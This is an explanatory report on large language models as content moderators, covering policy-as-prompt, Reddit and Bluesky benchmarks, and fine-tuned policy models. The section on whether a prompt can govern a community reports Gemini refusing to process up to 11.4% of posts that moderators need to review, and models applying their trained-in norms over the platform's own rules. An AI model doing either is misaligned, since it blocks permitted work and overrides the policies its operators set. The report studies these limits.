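# Large language models as content moderators: explanation, customisation and cost

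## How platforms moderate content, and what language models change

Content moderation means deciding whether material posted by users or advertisers breaks a platform's rules, and acting on that decision. The platform may delete the material, rank it lower in other people's feeds, or remove the account that posted it. In 2010, about a dozen Facebook employees did this by hand from a one-page checklist, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* (2024). The checklist grew to hundreds of pages and the team to thousands of moderators, most of whom worked for outside contractors. Facebook's parent company, Meta, has over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages, according to its undated page *Detecting violations*.

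That is still very few people for the job. Users post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023). If the total were two billion, each reviewer would have to check more than 130,000 items a day. Software has therefore long made most of the decisions. That software now includes large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which take in text, and increasingly images and video, and write text in reply. By mid-2026, LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

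### One post's path through the older system

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a crowd outside a place of worship, with a caption insulting the people in it. The platform first checks the picture against material it has already banned by computing a hash, a short string of data that serves as the file's fingerprint. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes perceptual hashing, which fingerprints features that a person would notice, such as the corners in an image, so that a cropped or watermarked copy still has a hash similar to the original's. The hashes used in computer security would miss such copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different string.

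In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed the murder of worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the first 24 hours people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times. Facebook's matching system automatically blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts, but roughly 300,000 copies got through. Facebook added the hashes of some 800 versions to a database that it shares with other large platforms. Matching can also block content that doesn't break the rules. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. Their fingerprints barely differ, so matching could block both images even though only the first breaks the rules.

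The crowd photograph is new, so matching finds nothing, and the post goes on to a classifier, a smaller machine-learning model trained on labelled examples to score content for a fixed set of violations. Platforms have used classifiers since about 2016. The classifier might give the post a score of 0.7 for hate speech. At Meta, a separate enforcement system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Meta reserved automatic removal for posts that were extremely likely to violate its rules. A score of 0.7 would probably be too low for that, so the post would join the queue for human review.

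A post can also reach the review queue through a complaint from another user. Reported posts once took up the vast majority of reviewers' time, and many were harmless. Meta now ranks the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Its software closes some user reports without a person seeing them.

When the post reaches the top of the queue, a reviewer looks at the picture and caption and chooses a label. Reviewers often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025). The platform acts on the label and keeps it as training data for the classifier. The user may get a notice, often with little or no explanation, and can appeal to the platform.

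### Why classifiers lag behind the rules

Suppose the platform changes its policy so that users may insult a religious institution but not its believers. The classifier learned statistical patterns from decisions made under the old rule, so nobody can update it by editing a sentence. The company has to rewrite its guidance, retrain its reviewers, and wait for them to label new posts under the new rule before it can retrain the model.

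Dave Willner described this cycle in a talk at Harvard, published in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024). Willner helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces such rules, at OpenAI. He said each policy change requires thousands or tens of thousands of examples. As a result, classifiers often enforce a version of the policy that the platform has already dropped.

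Willner's other complaint was that a classifier's decisions carry no meaning. A score of 95% indicates that a post resembles earlier violations, but not which clause of the policy it broke. The user therefore has no stated reason to dispute, and the engineer has little information for debugging.

Classifiers also learn the biases in their training data. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports that classifiers at Sony PlayStation scored friendly, celebratory mentions of minority groups as probably discriminatory. The classifiers had learned from previously moderated posts, in which those groups' names appeared mostly in abuse.

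### The case for and against human reviewers

Human reviewers can use context that the older software could not. A reviewer who knows the local slang may see that an insult is a joke between friends, and one who follows the news may recognise a violent photograph as journalism. Meta sends novel and context-dependent posts to human reviewers on the grounds that people tend to decide those better.

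Human moderators do not decide cases consistently. Willner recalled in a talk that he asked twelve full-time Facebook employees, each with a year's experience, to sort suspected child sexual abuse images into those the company should report to the authorities and those it should not. Working separately, they agreed about 40% of the time. With twelve people and two options, the average agreement between pairs cannot fall below 45%, so the figure presumably counts the images on which all twelve gave the same answer. The employees were well educated, and most people would expect this category to be the easiest. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules banned a list of specific things and anything else "sexually explicit", and the new moderators began removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

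Memory limits how well human reviewers can apply a policy. In Willner's experience, a usable policy runs to five or six pages, because nobody can apply a hundred-page document to a thousand posts a day. Reviewers read the rules, form a rough version in their heads and work from that until someone corrects them. A day later, they can seldom say why they removed a particular post. Turnover adds to the problem. Workers on Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average, so the company was constantly training new people.

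Moderation can also harm the reviewers, whose work mixes dull spam with graphic violence and sexual abuse. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed moderators at one international company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in over a quarter of them. A survey like this cannot show how much of the distress the work caused.

Just Security objects that platforms brought much of this on themselves. For 15 years they used contractors with an incentive to keep pay down, when they could have employed moderators directly, paid them better, and offered proper counselling and a career. The objection is fair for turnover and training, and probably for some of the distress. But better pay would not help anyone remember a hundred pages of rules, and it would add to the cost of an already expensive process.

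### Reading the rule and the post together

In a method known as policy-as-prompt, an LLM receives the platform's written rule, the post, and an instruction to apply the rule to the post, all in the same input. It returns a verdict, such as "violates", and can include a rationale, the written reasons for the verdict. For the crowd photograph, the rationale might state that the caption attacks believers for their faith, name the clause that forbids this, and add that the exception for news reporting does not apply. If the platform rewrites the clause, the model receives the new wording with the next post, and nobody has to label anything first.

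In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* brought the idea to a wide public. GPT-4, then the company's leading model, is now several generations old, so the proposal matters today mainly as the origin of the method. Policy experts wrote a rule and used it to label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labelled the same examples using only the written rule. Where the labels differed, the experts asked the model to explain its choices, looked for ambiguity in the rule and revised the wording. They repeated this until they were satisfied. For large volumes, OpenAI suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

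OpenAI said that this cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours, made labels more consistent and eased the mental strain on human moderators. It also warned that the model might carry biases from its training and that people should keep checking its output. The speed claim is the easiest to believe, since the loop removes the slowest step, mass relabelling. However, the claim is about drafting rules, and a policy that experts have revised until a model labels a small set of examples correctly may still do badly on other posts.

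OpenAI made more modest claims about accuracy. It reported that GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced, well-trained ones. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* (2023) reported the result slightly more favourably, with GPT-4 ahead of the lightly trained group. Willner, who was at OpenAI during the early experiments, recalled reaching more than 90% consistency with his own decisions within a week or two. Agreement with one expert is useful when that expert wrote the policy, but it doesn't measure performance on a live platform.

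### How to score a moderator

Comparisons of reviewers, classifiers and LLMs use the same four numbers. In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 break its rules. The prevalence, which is the share of all posts that break the rules, is therefore 1%. A system flags 150 posts, 80 of which break the rules.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged posts that really break the rules | 80 of 150, or 53% |
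| Recall | share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | 0.64 |

Low precision means that innocent users lose posts, 70 in this case, while low recall means that harmful posts stay up. Raising the threshold for a flag usually improves precision but lowers recall. F1 combines the two into one figure, which is useful for ranking systems, but it weights them equally and a platform may not. Accuracy is close to useless when few posts are harmful, because a system that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99% of these posts.

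Prevalence also affects how well a test result carries over to real traffic. Suppose the same system, with the same error rates on each kind of post, is tested on 10,000 posts, half of which break the rules. Recall stays at 80%, but precision rises to 99% and F1 to 0.89, only because there are fewer innocent posts to flag by mistake. Researchers often build test sets with far more violations than a platform would see, so a system that scores well on one can still wrongly remove a great many posts in practice.

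Meta stated in 2023 that, for most kinds of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the content the company acted on before anyone reported it. This figure excludes violations that neither software nor users noticed, so it does not measure recall.

### Three claimed gains and two doubts

Advocates of LLM moderation make three main claims for it, one of which is that it can explain decisions better. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists better explanations among the potential benefits in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). A written rationale could tell users which rule they broke and give auditors a record to examine. Willner called the model's output "reason-shaped" and thought a policy writer could use it to find and fix a badly worded rule whether or not any real reasoning lay behind it. But a user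 who wants to know why a post was removed needs the stated reason to be the one that produced the decision.

The second claim is that moderation rules become easy to adapt. If the rules are only text, a small forum can have its own as easily as a large platform can, and either can test new wording before adopting it. Willner has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a start-up that sells LLM moderation to platforms.

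The third, lower cost, depends on what the LLM replaces. Just Security expected LLMs to be far cheaper than large teams of reviewers. But they are more expensive than classifiers, and Willner compared moderating with GPT-4 to driving a Ferrari to the grocery store. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by engineers at Google, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) write that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so companies tend to keep LLMs for the difficult cases.

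The first of the two doubts is whether verdicts are robust when posts are ambiguous, oddly phrased or written to deceive. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, warned in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (2026) that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University and collaborators tested whether LLMs can tell a hateful statement from a post that repeats the statement in order to argue against it. Bernard reports that the models typically failed in at least 15 to 20% of cases. Prompting them to work through the question in steps substantially reduced the errors.

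The other doubt is whether platforms can easily adapt LLMs to their own rules. An LLM may apply a notion of hate speech or nudity learned in training instead of the definition it is given. Kath and colleagues describe research in which some models flagged too little abuse, while others, with extra training to make them cautious, flagged too much. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and versions of the prompt. If that tendency also persists when the policy text changes, a platform could rewrite its rule and still get much the same decisions.

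## Giving the model a platform's rules in words

A policy-as-prompt request usually begins with an instruction to judge the post only by the rules supplied. The policy and the post come next, followed by a description of the required answer. A program has to read that answer, so designers usually ask for a short record with fixed fields, such as the label, the rule number, a confidence score and a one-sentence explanation.

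Take an invented classified-ads site with a one-line rule:

> Rule 4. Users may not sell or give away live animals.

A user writes that two kittens from Hillside Rescue need a home and that the adoption fee is £60. The site's software puts the rule and the advert into the prompt, and the model returns "violates, rule 4". The site then decides that it has been too strict and adds a sentence:

> Registered animal shelters may offer animals for adoption.

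When the same advert comes in again, the prompt contains the exception, so the verdict should change to "does not violate". But unlike the old rule, the exception depends on whether Hillside Rescue is registered, which the advert doesn't show. A breeder can type the word "rescue" too. The site has to either give the model a list of registered shelters or reword the exception to depend on something in the advert. Missing facts like this account for many of the errors that researchers have since found.

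### Early tests on Reddit

Reddit was a natural place to try the method because each of its communities, called subreddits, writes its own rules and relies on volunteers to enforce them. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the description and numbered rules of 95 subreddits, one subreddit at a time. For each, they sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 they had left up. They asked the model whether it would remove each comment, under which rule, and why.

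In the median subreddit, the model's verdict matched the moderators' decision 64% of the time. Its precision was 83% and its recall 40%, so moderators had usually removed the comments it flagged, but it missed most of their removals. Results varied widely between communities. On r/movies, precision reached 95% and recall 68%. On r/askscience, where a moderator often needs outside knowledge to judge an answer, the model caught 11% of removals. On one adult subreddit, most of its errors were flagging comments that moderators had left up, partly because it flagged the sexual material that the community exists to share.

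The researchers then followed 62 of the communities in real time in late 2023. Moderators there removed about 2% of comments, and the model's precision fell to 6%. Nearly all of that fall occurred because removed comments were much rarer than in the balanced test, since even in that test the model had wrongly flagged about 8% of the comments that moderators left up. Some of the flags counted as wrong were moderators' oversights. When two raters reread the model's apparent errors on r/worldnews, they agreed with the model on 48% of the comments that it had flagged and moderators had kept.

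Kumar and colleagues reran the model on 4,131 replies it had misjudged, this time including the comment each one replied to, which corrected 35% of the errors. They reran only the errors, though, so the test could not show how many correct verdicts the added context would have made wrong.

Their clearest evidence that the written rule affects the model's judgments came from a simpler task. They asked GPT-3.5 to rate 1,000 comments for toxicity, with and without a one-sentence definition of the term. Without the definition, recall dropped from 84% to 13%. They also found that enforcement can change even when a platform's policy stays the same. With the same prompts and comments, OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a median recall of 40%, compared with 63% for the March version.

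*LLM-Mod* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 744 Reddit posts. The model cleared 92% of the 600 posts that broke no rule and caught 43% of the 144 that broke one. The test set was weak, since the researchers wrote 47 of the violating posts themselves and had ChatGPT draft another 61, so the individual cases are more informative than the totals. One history subreddit bans hypothetical questions, and the model caught a post asking what Alexander the Great would have conquered next if he had lived longer. Another subreddit requires users to argue for a view that they hold, but the model passed a post that reported a friend's belief that running is the best exercise and mildly disagreed with it. The model missed this violation even though it could explain the subreddit's terms. When the researchers asked it to define a "neutral stance", which the subreddit forbids, it did so well and consistently.

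GPT-3.5 is many generations old, so its scores don't predict how well a current model would moderate a platform. But current models, like GPT-3.5, still do worse on norms particular to one community than on abuse that almost every platform bans.

### Writing policy for a machine

Policy teams used to write for human readers, who could ask what a sentence meant. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, argues that writing for a model is a different job. Older classifiers learned a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so a few bad labels made little difference. When the policy is given to a model as a prompt, an ambiguous sentence directly affects the verdicts, and the writer can find out how the model interprets it only by testing it on posts that experts have already judged.

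To test how much a policy's presentation matters, researchers worked with moderators from a large music platform, who labelled 2,115 user requests for playlists. The categories included hate, self-harm, sexual content and attempts to trick the model. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several versions. Its verdicts were most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy version. Separately, the researchers added further facts and examples to the policy in stages, and accuracy rose on average, though unevenly across categories. If padding lowers accuracy and information raises it, which would explain both results, a policy writer with a limited number of words would do better to use them on cases and exceptions than on restating the rule.

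Two other versions, one condensed and one with altered punctuation, scored about 79% but produced different verdicts on some requests. A team that tracks only the overall score could edit its punctuation, see the same score, and miss that some users' requests had switched from allowed to forbidden.

This makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad decision. The fault may lie in the policy's wording, in the model's handling of it, or in a formatting change that an engineer thought trivial. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, similar to a programmer's version history. They also expect engineering and policy jobs to merge. An engineer who edits a prompt is now editing policy, usually without training in it, and a policy writer needs to know how models go wrong.

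Their larger worry is that platforms will come to prefer the rules that models handle well. They compare this with the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, a common set of broadcasting standards that made local stations' programmes more alike. This is a prediction, and they give no example of a platform that has simplified a rule for this reason. The kitten advert does show that the incentive exists. The site can build a way to check which shelters are registered, but it is cheaper to write a cruder exception that the model can apply from the advert alone.

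### ModerationBench

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) introduced ModerationBench, a much fuller test of the method on a live platform's posts. The researchers assembled four sets of 1,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public, and labelled every post themselves.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share breaking the rules, by their own labels |
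|---|---|---|
| Random | evenly across the months from March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | posts by verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

The nine labels cover pornography, sexually suggestive content, sexual cartoons, nudity, graphic media, self-harm, rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky's software applies the first six, using fixed thresholds on scores from Hive, a commercial image classifier. Human moderators apply the other three. Bluesky allows consensual adult content that carries the right label, so a "violating" post in this benchmark needs a label but may not have to be removed.

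Two of the researchers judged each post separately, following Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled the remaining disputes. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of them was a professional moderator. Most of their disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, which are also the labels Bluesky leaves to people.

Each model then judged the posts under four versions of the policy. The shortest contained only the labels and their definitions, at 242 words. The second added 1,574 words of principles from Bluesky's community guidelines (the policy's "rationale" in the benchmark). The third instead added 1,198 words of details on what each label covers and exempts. The longest contained all three parts. Bluesky does not publish the rules that its moderators follow, so the researchers had to reconstruct the details. They used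 an LLM to turn Hive's technical documentation into policy points, and took some phrases from Bluesky's transparency report.

With the labels alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the human labellers did. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. The principles also helped, but less consistently. The rudeness label suggests why the details reduced flagging. Taken literally, its short definition would cover crude language that attacks no person or group, which the details exempt.

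These are the results on the random posts, where each model had the full policy:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba, open-weight) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The best model's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, but the comparison is based on very few violating posts. A 2.7% violation rate means about 27 such posts, but an appendix gives 2.4%, and the recall figures fit a count of 24. On that count, Gemini caught 16 and Bluesky's system caught 3, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The four models caught between 14 and 16 each, which is too close to rank them by recall. They differ mainly in how many posts they flagged wrongly, about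 13 for Gemini and 31 for GPT-5.6.

Violations are as common in the random set as on the platform itself, so its precision figures reflect real use better than those of most benchmarks. Nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong. At that rate, roughly 15 million of the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected over those ten months would have been wrongly labelled. Bluesky's system made no wrong flags in this sample, but it missed almost all violations. A platform more concerned about wrong labels than missed violations could reasonably keep the old system, or use the model only to suggest posts for a person to check.

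The comparison also favours the models because they and the labellers worked from the same published definitions, while Bluesky's moderators followed rules that nobody outside the company has seen. Some of Bluesky's apparent errors may be the result of a different policy.

The other sets can't show which system is better, because the researchers selected two of them by what Bluesky had done. On the moderated posts, all four models scored 0.92 and Bluesky scored 0.91, with perfect recall because the set included only posts it had moderated. On the near-moderated posts, the models scored between 0.77 and 0.83, and Bluesky scored zero because it had moderated none of them. Those results do show that Bluesky misses many violations similar to the ones it finds, and that the models catch 84 to 88% of them. The set can't be used to estimate how common such misses are across the platform, because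 the researchers built it by searching 40 million posts for the closest matches to moderated ones. None of the four models flagged a safe post.

Bluesky's policy is also easy in at least one way, because its full text is only about 3,000 words, compared with 9,400 for X, 10,600 for TikTok and 26,300 for Meta. More detail helped at Bluesky's length, but it may not keep helping at nine times that length. The models were given each post alone, without the conversation around it, the pages it linked to, or any video or sound. This matters particularly for rudeness because, as in the Reddit tests, a reply may make sense only beside the post it answers. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may well score higher.

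### Past decisions in place of rules

A platform can also guide a model with precedents. Majumdar and colleagues liken written rules to civil law, which rests on written codes, and precedents to common law, which draws on earlier rulings. For the precedent approach, they kept the short label definitions, dropped the principles and details, and showed the model ten posts that Bluesky had given each label, along with ten safe posts. They chose the examples at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by their similarity to the post under review.

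Typical examples worked best. Gemini scored 0.59 on the random posts with them, against 0.60 with the full written policy, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.42 against 0.41. Gemma fell from 0.52 to 0.47. It caught 92% of the violating posts instead of 67%, but wrongly flagged many more posts. Most of the other open-weight models did worse with examples than with rules.

Choosing the examples most similar to each post gave poor results. Ten models wrongly flagged an average of 29% of harmless posts when given similar examples, compared with 14% when given typical ones. The most common wrong label was "rude". One likely reason is that a harmless post containing a swear word appears next to many labelled posts that resemble it and only a few safe ones. The examples also carry Bluesky's labels, which are imperfect, since the human labellers disagreed with about one in six of them.

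Examples are much more expensive than written details because each one can add several images to the prompt. Labelling all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $41 with the full policy and $113 with typical examples. With GPT-5.6, the cost rose 32-fold, from $63 to $2,001. Examples also slowed Gemma by a factor of about 6.5, to around ten posts a minute. Written details slowed it much less. Gemma handled about 49 posts with text and an image per minute with the full policy, compared with 61 with the labels alone.

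On this evidence, a platform should write out its policy before it collects precedents. The researchers did not test the full policy with a few hard cases added, but Palla and colleagues' result with added examples suggests that the combination could work better than either approach alone.

Models fine-tuned to catch unsafe chatbot conversations did badly at this job. Meta's Llama Guard 4, using its own list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt it reached 0.24, well below the 0.44 of Llama 4, the general-purpose model from the same family. It still let through insults and nudity even though the policy named them. Mistral's Shieldstral, which was trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13, against 0.35 for a general Mistral model. This comparison is a little unfair, since Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters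 and the general model has 24 billion. The Llama Guard result matters more for the claim that LLMs adapt easily to each platform's rules, because a new definition of harm in the prompt may only partly replace the one a model learned in training.

### One policy, two readings

Given the same policy, Gemma and Qwen usually chose the same label. To study their disagreements, Majumdar and colleagues asked each model to label a moderated post and then quote the policy passages that supported its label. They divided the policy into 177 rules, about half of which each model never cited. The models tended to cite the same rules when they agreed on a label and very different ones when they disagreed.

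One post read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the policy's ban on promoting violence, while Qwen judged it safe, citing the policy's protection for harsh political commentary. The policy doesn't specify which passage takes precedence. Similarly, when the models disagreed about rudeness, Gemma tended to cite the definition and Qwen the exceptions. The models produced these citations after their verdicts, so the cited passages could support the decisions but did not necessarily lead to them.

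Where the models disagreed, two of the researchers then judged which had made the better decision. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 earlier on the same scale. When one model answered "rude" and the other "safe", they preferred the same decision in 40% of cases. A better model would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the people grading it do not agree on the answer.

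Experienced moderators also disagree with one another. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits that publish their logs. About one in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions. The researchers gave six LLMs, including GPT-5 Mini, each subreddit's rules and description and asked whether to approve or remove a comment. They scored the answers by averaging the F1 scores for approvals and removals, on samples split evenly between the two, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

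The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases where human moderators had not disagreed and 0.51 where they had. The second score is close to guessing, and even the first is poor compared with the Bluesky scores. Some of the gap is because the subreddits were mostly political and the models were small or old by current standards, but local rules probably explain more. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) likewise found that prompted models reach only moderate accuracy on Reddit and perform poorly on rules that go beyond incivility and hate speech. A ban on nudity means much the same thing everywhere, but what counts as trolling in r/conspiracy depends on its users' habits, which the numbered rules barely describe.

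### Can a prompt govern a community?

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in a prompt can never fully control a model's behaviour. In their account, the platform cannot see all the instructions that the model is given, and the developer's rules are meant to take precedence if they conflict with the platform's. They draw on a review of 287 papers, *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), which found contradictory evidence on whether standing instructions steer models reliably. Some of the papers report that instructions reduce unsafe output or enforce a company's policy. Others report that models lose track of instructions in long prompts, and follow the values their developers trained into them more reliably than values a user has defined.

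In ModerationBench, Gemini refused to process up to 0.7% of the moderated posts under the written policy. When the prompt also contained past posts as examples, the figure reached 11.4%, because Google's filter blocked the request before the model could answer. The blocked posts were often sexual images, which a moderation system has to review. The open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own machines, refused nothing. A platform can therefore avoid some of these refusals by hosting its own model.

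The benchmark also supports the general point that a prompt guarantees nothing. The best model missed a third of the violating posts in the random sample, even though its prompt contained the whole policy. But no moderation system offers a guarantee, and Bluesky's existing one missed far more. It matters more whether changing the policy's wording changes the verdicts in the intended direction, and the evidence that it does is stronger than Neumann and colleagues allow. Across the models tested, adding exceptions to the policy roughly halved the flagging rate and brought it closer to the human rate.

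That does not yet show that a model will follow any rule it is given. Majumdar and colleagues added detail to a single policy. They did not reverse a rule, as the classified-ads site did with its kittens, or ask a model to permit something that most platforms forbid, and they call the effect of policy changes an open question. The older evidence is discouraging. GPT-3.5 flagged sexual content in a subreddit devoted to it, and *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) warned that models may recommend generally accepted good behaviour on servers that had deliberately avoided such rules to encourage free speech. Communities with unusual rules would be wise to test the most unusual ones first.

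Neumann and colleagues also object that using a model to make decisions could harm a community even if every verdict were correct. Besides applying rules, volunteer moderators argue about hard cases, revise the wording, and learn what their community will accept. If a model decides instead, the members lose that practice, and the community may begin to rewrite its guidelines to suit the model. Moderators might also keep the prompt secret for fear that users would exploit it, which would hide the rules from the members they govern. Neumann and colleagues conclude that LLMs should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, partly because a model cannot take responsibility for what it decides.

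The objection is much weaker for a large commercial platform, where specialists write the policy and contract reviewers apply it with little say in its wording. There, the drafting loop that OpenAI described in 2023 may even produce more discussion, since the experts re-examine the policy text when the model's decisions differ from theirs. In a volunteer community, the loss could be serious. When one human moderator reversed another in the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, the moderator who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average. Moderators presumably gain some of that experience by making decisions and seeing colleagues overturn them. If a model makes the routine decisions, newcomers get less practice, and over time fewer people in the community can tell when the model is wrong.

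Cruder automation has already created extra work for these communities. In 87% of the disputed cases, a bot made the first decision and a person made the last, typically restoring a comment the bot had removed. One keyword filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on a list meant to block discussion of transgender topics. An LLM that reads the whole sentence should make far fewer mistakes like that. Volunteers would then have more time for the cases worth debating, though they would still need a way to identify them.

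## Training a model to follow changing rules

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of a task, can make a model worse at moderation, as it seems to have done for the two safety models that Majumdar and colleagues tested. It is still attractive because it can bring a small, cheap model close to the accuracy of a large one. The result depends largely on the examples. A developer can train a model on one list of harms until the list is effectively built in, or on many policies that contradict one another, so that the model can predict the right label only by using the policy in its prompt.

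### Llama Guard and the fixed list

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 to screen conversations with chatbots. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) drew up six categories of harm, including criminal planning and sexual content. Meta's red team, the staff who probe its models for weaknesses, then labelled 13,997 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. The researchers used three quarters of these pairs to fine-tune Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Of the user messages, 3,915 involved criminal planning and only 89 involved self-harm.

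The model takes in a list of categories with their descriptions, followed by the conversation. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories violated. Since the list is part of the prompt, a developer can change it. Inan and colleagues prepared the model for some such changes by removing categories at random from some of the training prompts. When they removed the category that a message violated, they changed the message's label to "safe", which taught the model to ignore harms missing from the list. But they never changed the descriptions of the categories, so the model got no practice with categories that a platform had redefined.

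Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, accepts images and uses 14 categories, according to the copy of Meta's model card on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page. On Meta's own English test set, scored against the categories it was trained on, it caught 69% of violations and wrongly flagged 11% of safe replies. Meta left out comparisons with rival models because those models follow different policies. The categories suit a chatbot but fit many platforms badly. One covers specialised medical, legal and financial advice, which people go to some forums to get, and none covers spam or ordinary rudeness.

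### Training on a policy and a verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a free download, in versions with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It takes in a written policy and a text, and returns a verdict with its written reasoning. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the in-house tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard. Safety Reasoner labelled examples under a given policy and earned a reward when its label matched a human expert's. OpenAI presents gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of the same approach, but gives no figures for the training data.

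In the main test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The same models without the extra training scored about 32%, and GPT-5 Thinking, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, scored 43.2%. These figures look low because the scoring is strict. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time, if its errors were independent.

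The training clearly helped, though OpenAI did not report whether the test policies were new to the models. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, OpenAI used a short policy written for the test. The extra training raised F1 on this set by only three to four points, to about 0.80, slightly below GPT-5 Thinking's 0.81.

### CoPE and contradictory examples

Zentropi, the start-up that Willner co-founded, built a much smaller policy-reading model called CoPE, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. It takes a policy and a text and returns 0 or 1, with no explanation.

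In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the same texts under policies that required different labels, to stop it from succeeding by guessing what most people find offensive. One hate speech policy might ban even subtle slights against a long list of groups, while another might ban only violent threats against a few. A mild insult would violate the first policy but not the second, so a model with a fixed idea of hate speech would mislabel it under one of them.

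This works only if each policy leads to one clear answer. To find vague wording, the researchers had an LLM paraphrase each policy, then ran SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, on the same texts under both versions. Where the labels differed, people decided which was more faithful to the policy and revised the policy's wording. They repeated this until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. They then made four stricter or looser versions of each finished policy. In some areas they also made versions with small changes, such as removing one protected group, for a total of roughly 15 to 25 policies per area.

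The procedure saved a lot of labelling because people reviewed only the texts on which the two versions disagreed. But if SafetyKit made the same mistake under both wordings, nobody reviewed it, and it went into the training data as a correct answer.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy versions that they had kept out of training. These are the F1 scores on their own test sets:

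| Harm area | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | not on its list |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | not on its list |

On sexual content, everything Llama Guard 3 flagged was a violation, but it caught only 43% of violations, as one would expect if its built-in definition is narrower than the policy. But it nearly matched the other models on Ethos, a public hate speech dataset labelled by other researchers, scoring 0.83 against 0.84 for both CoPE and GPT-4o. A platform with a fairly conventional definition of hate speech may therefore gain little from a model that can follow unusual definitions.

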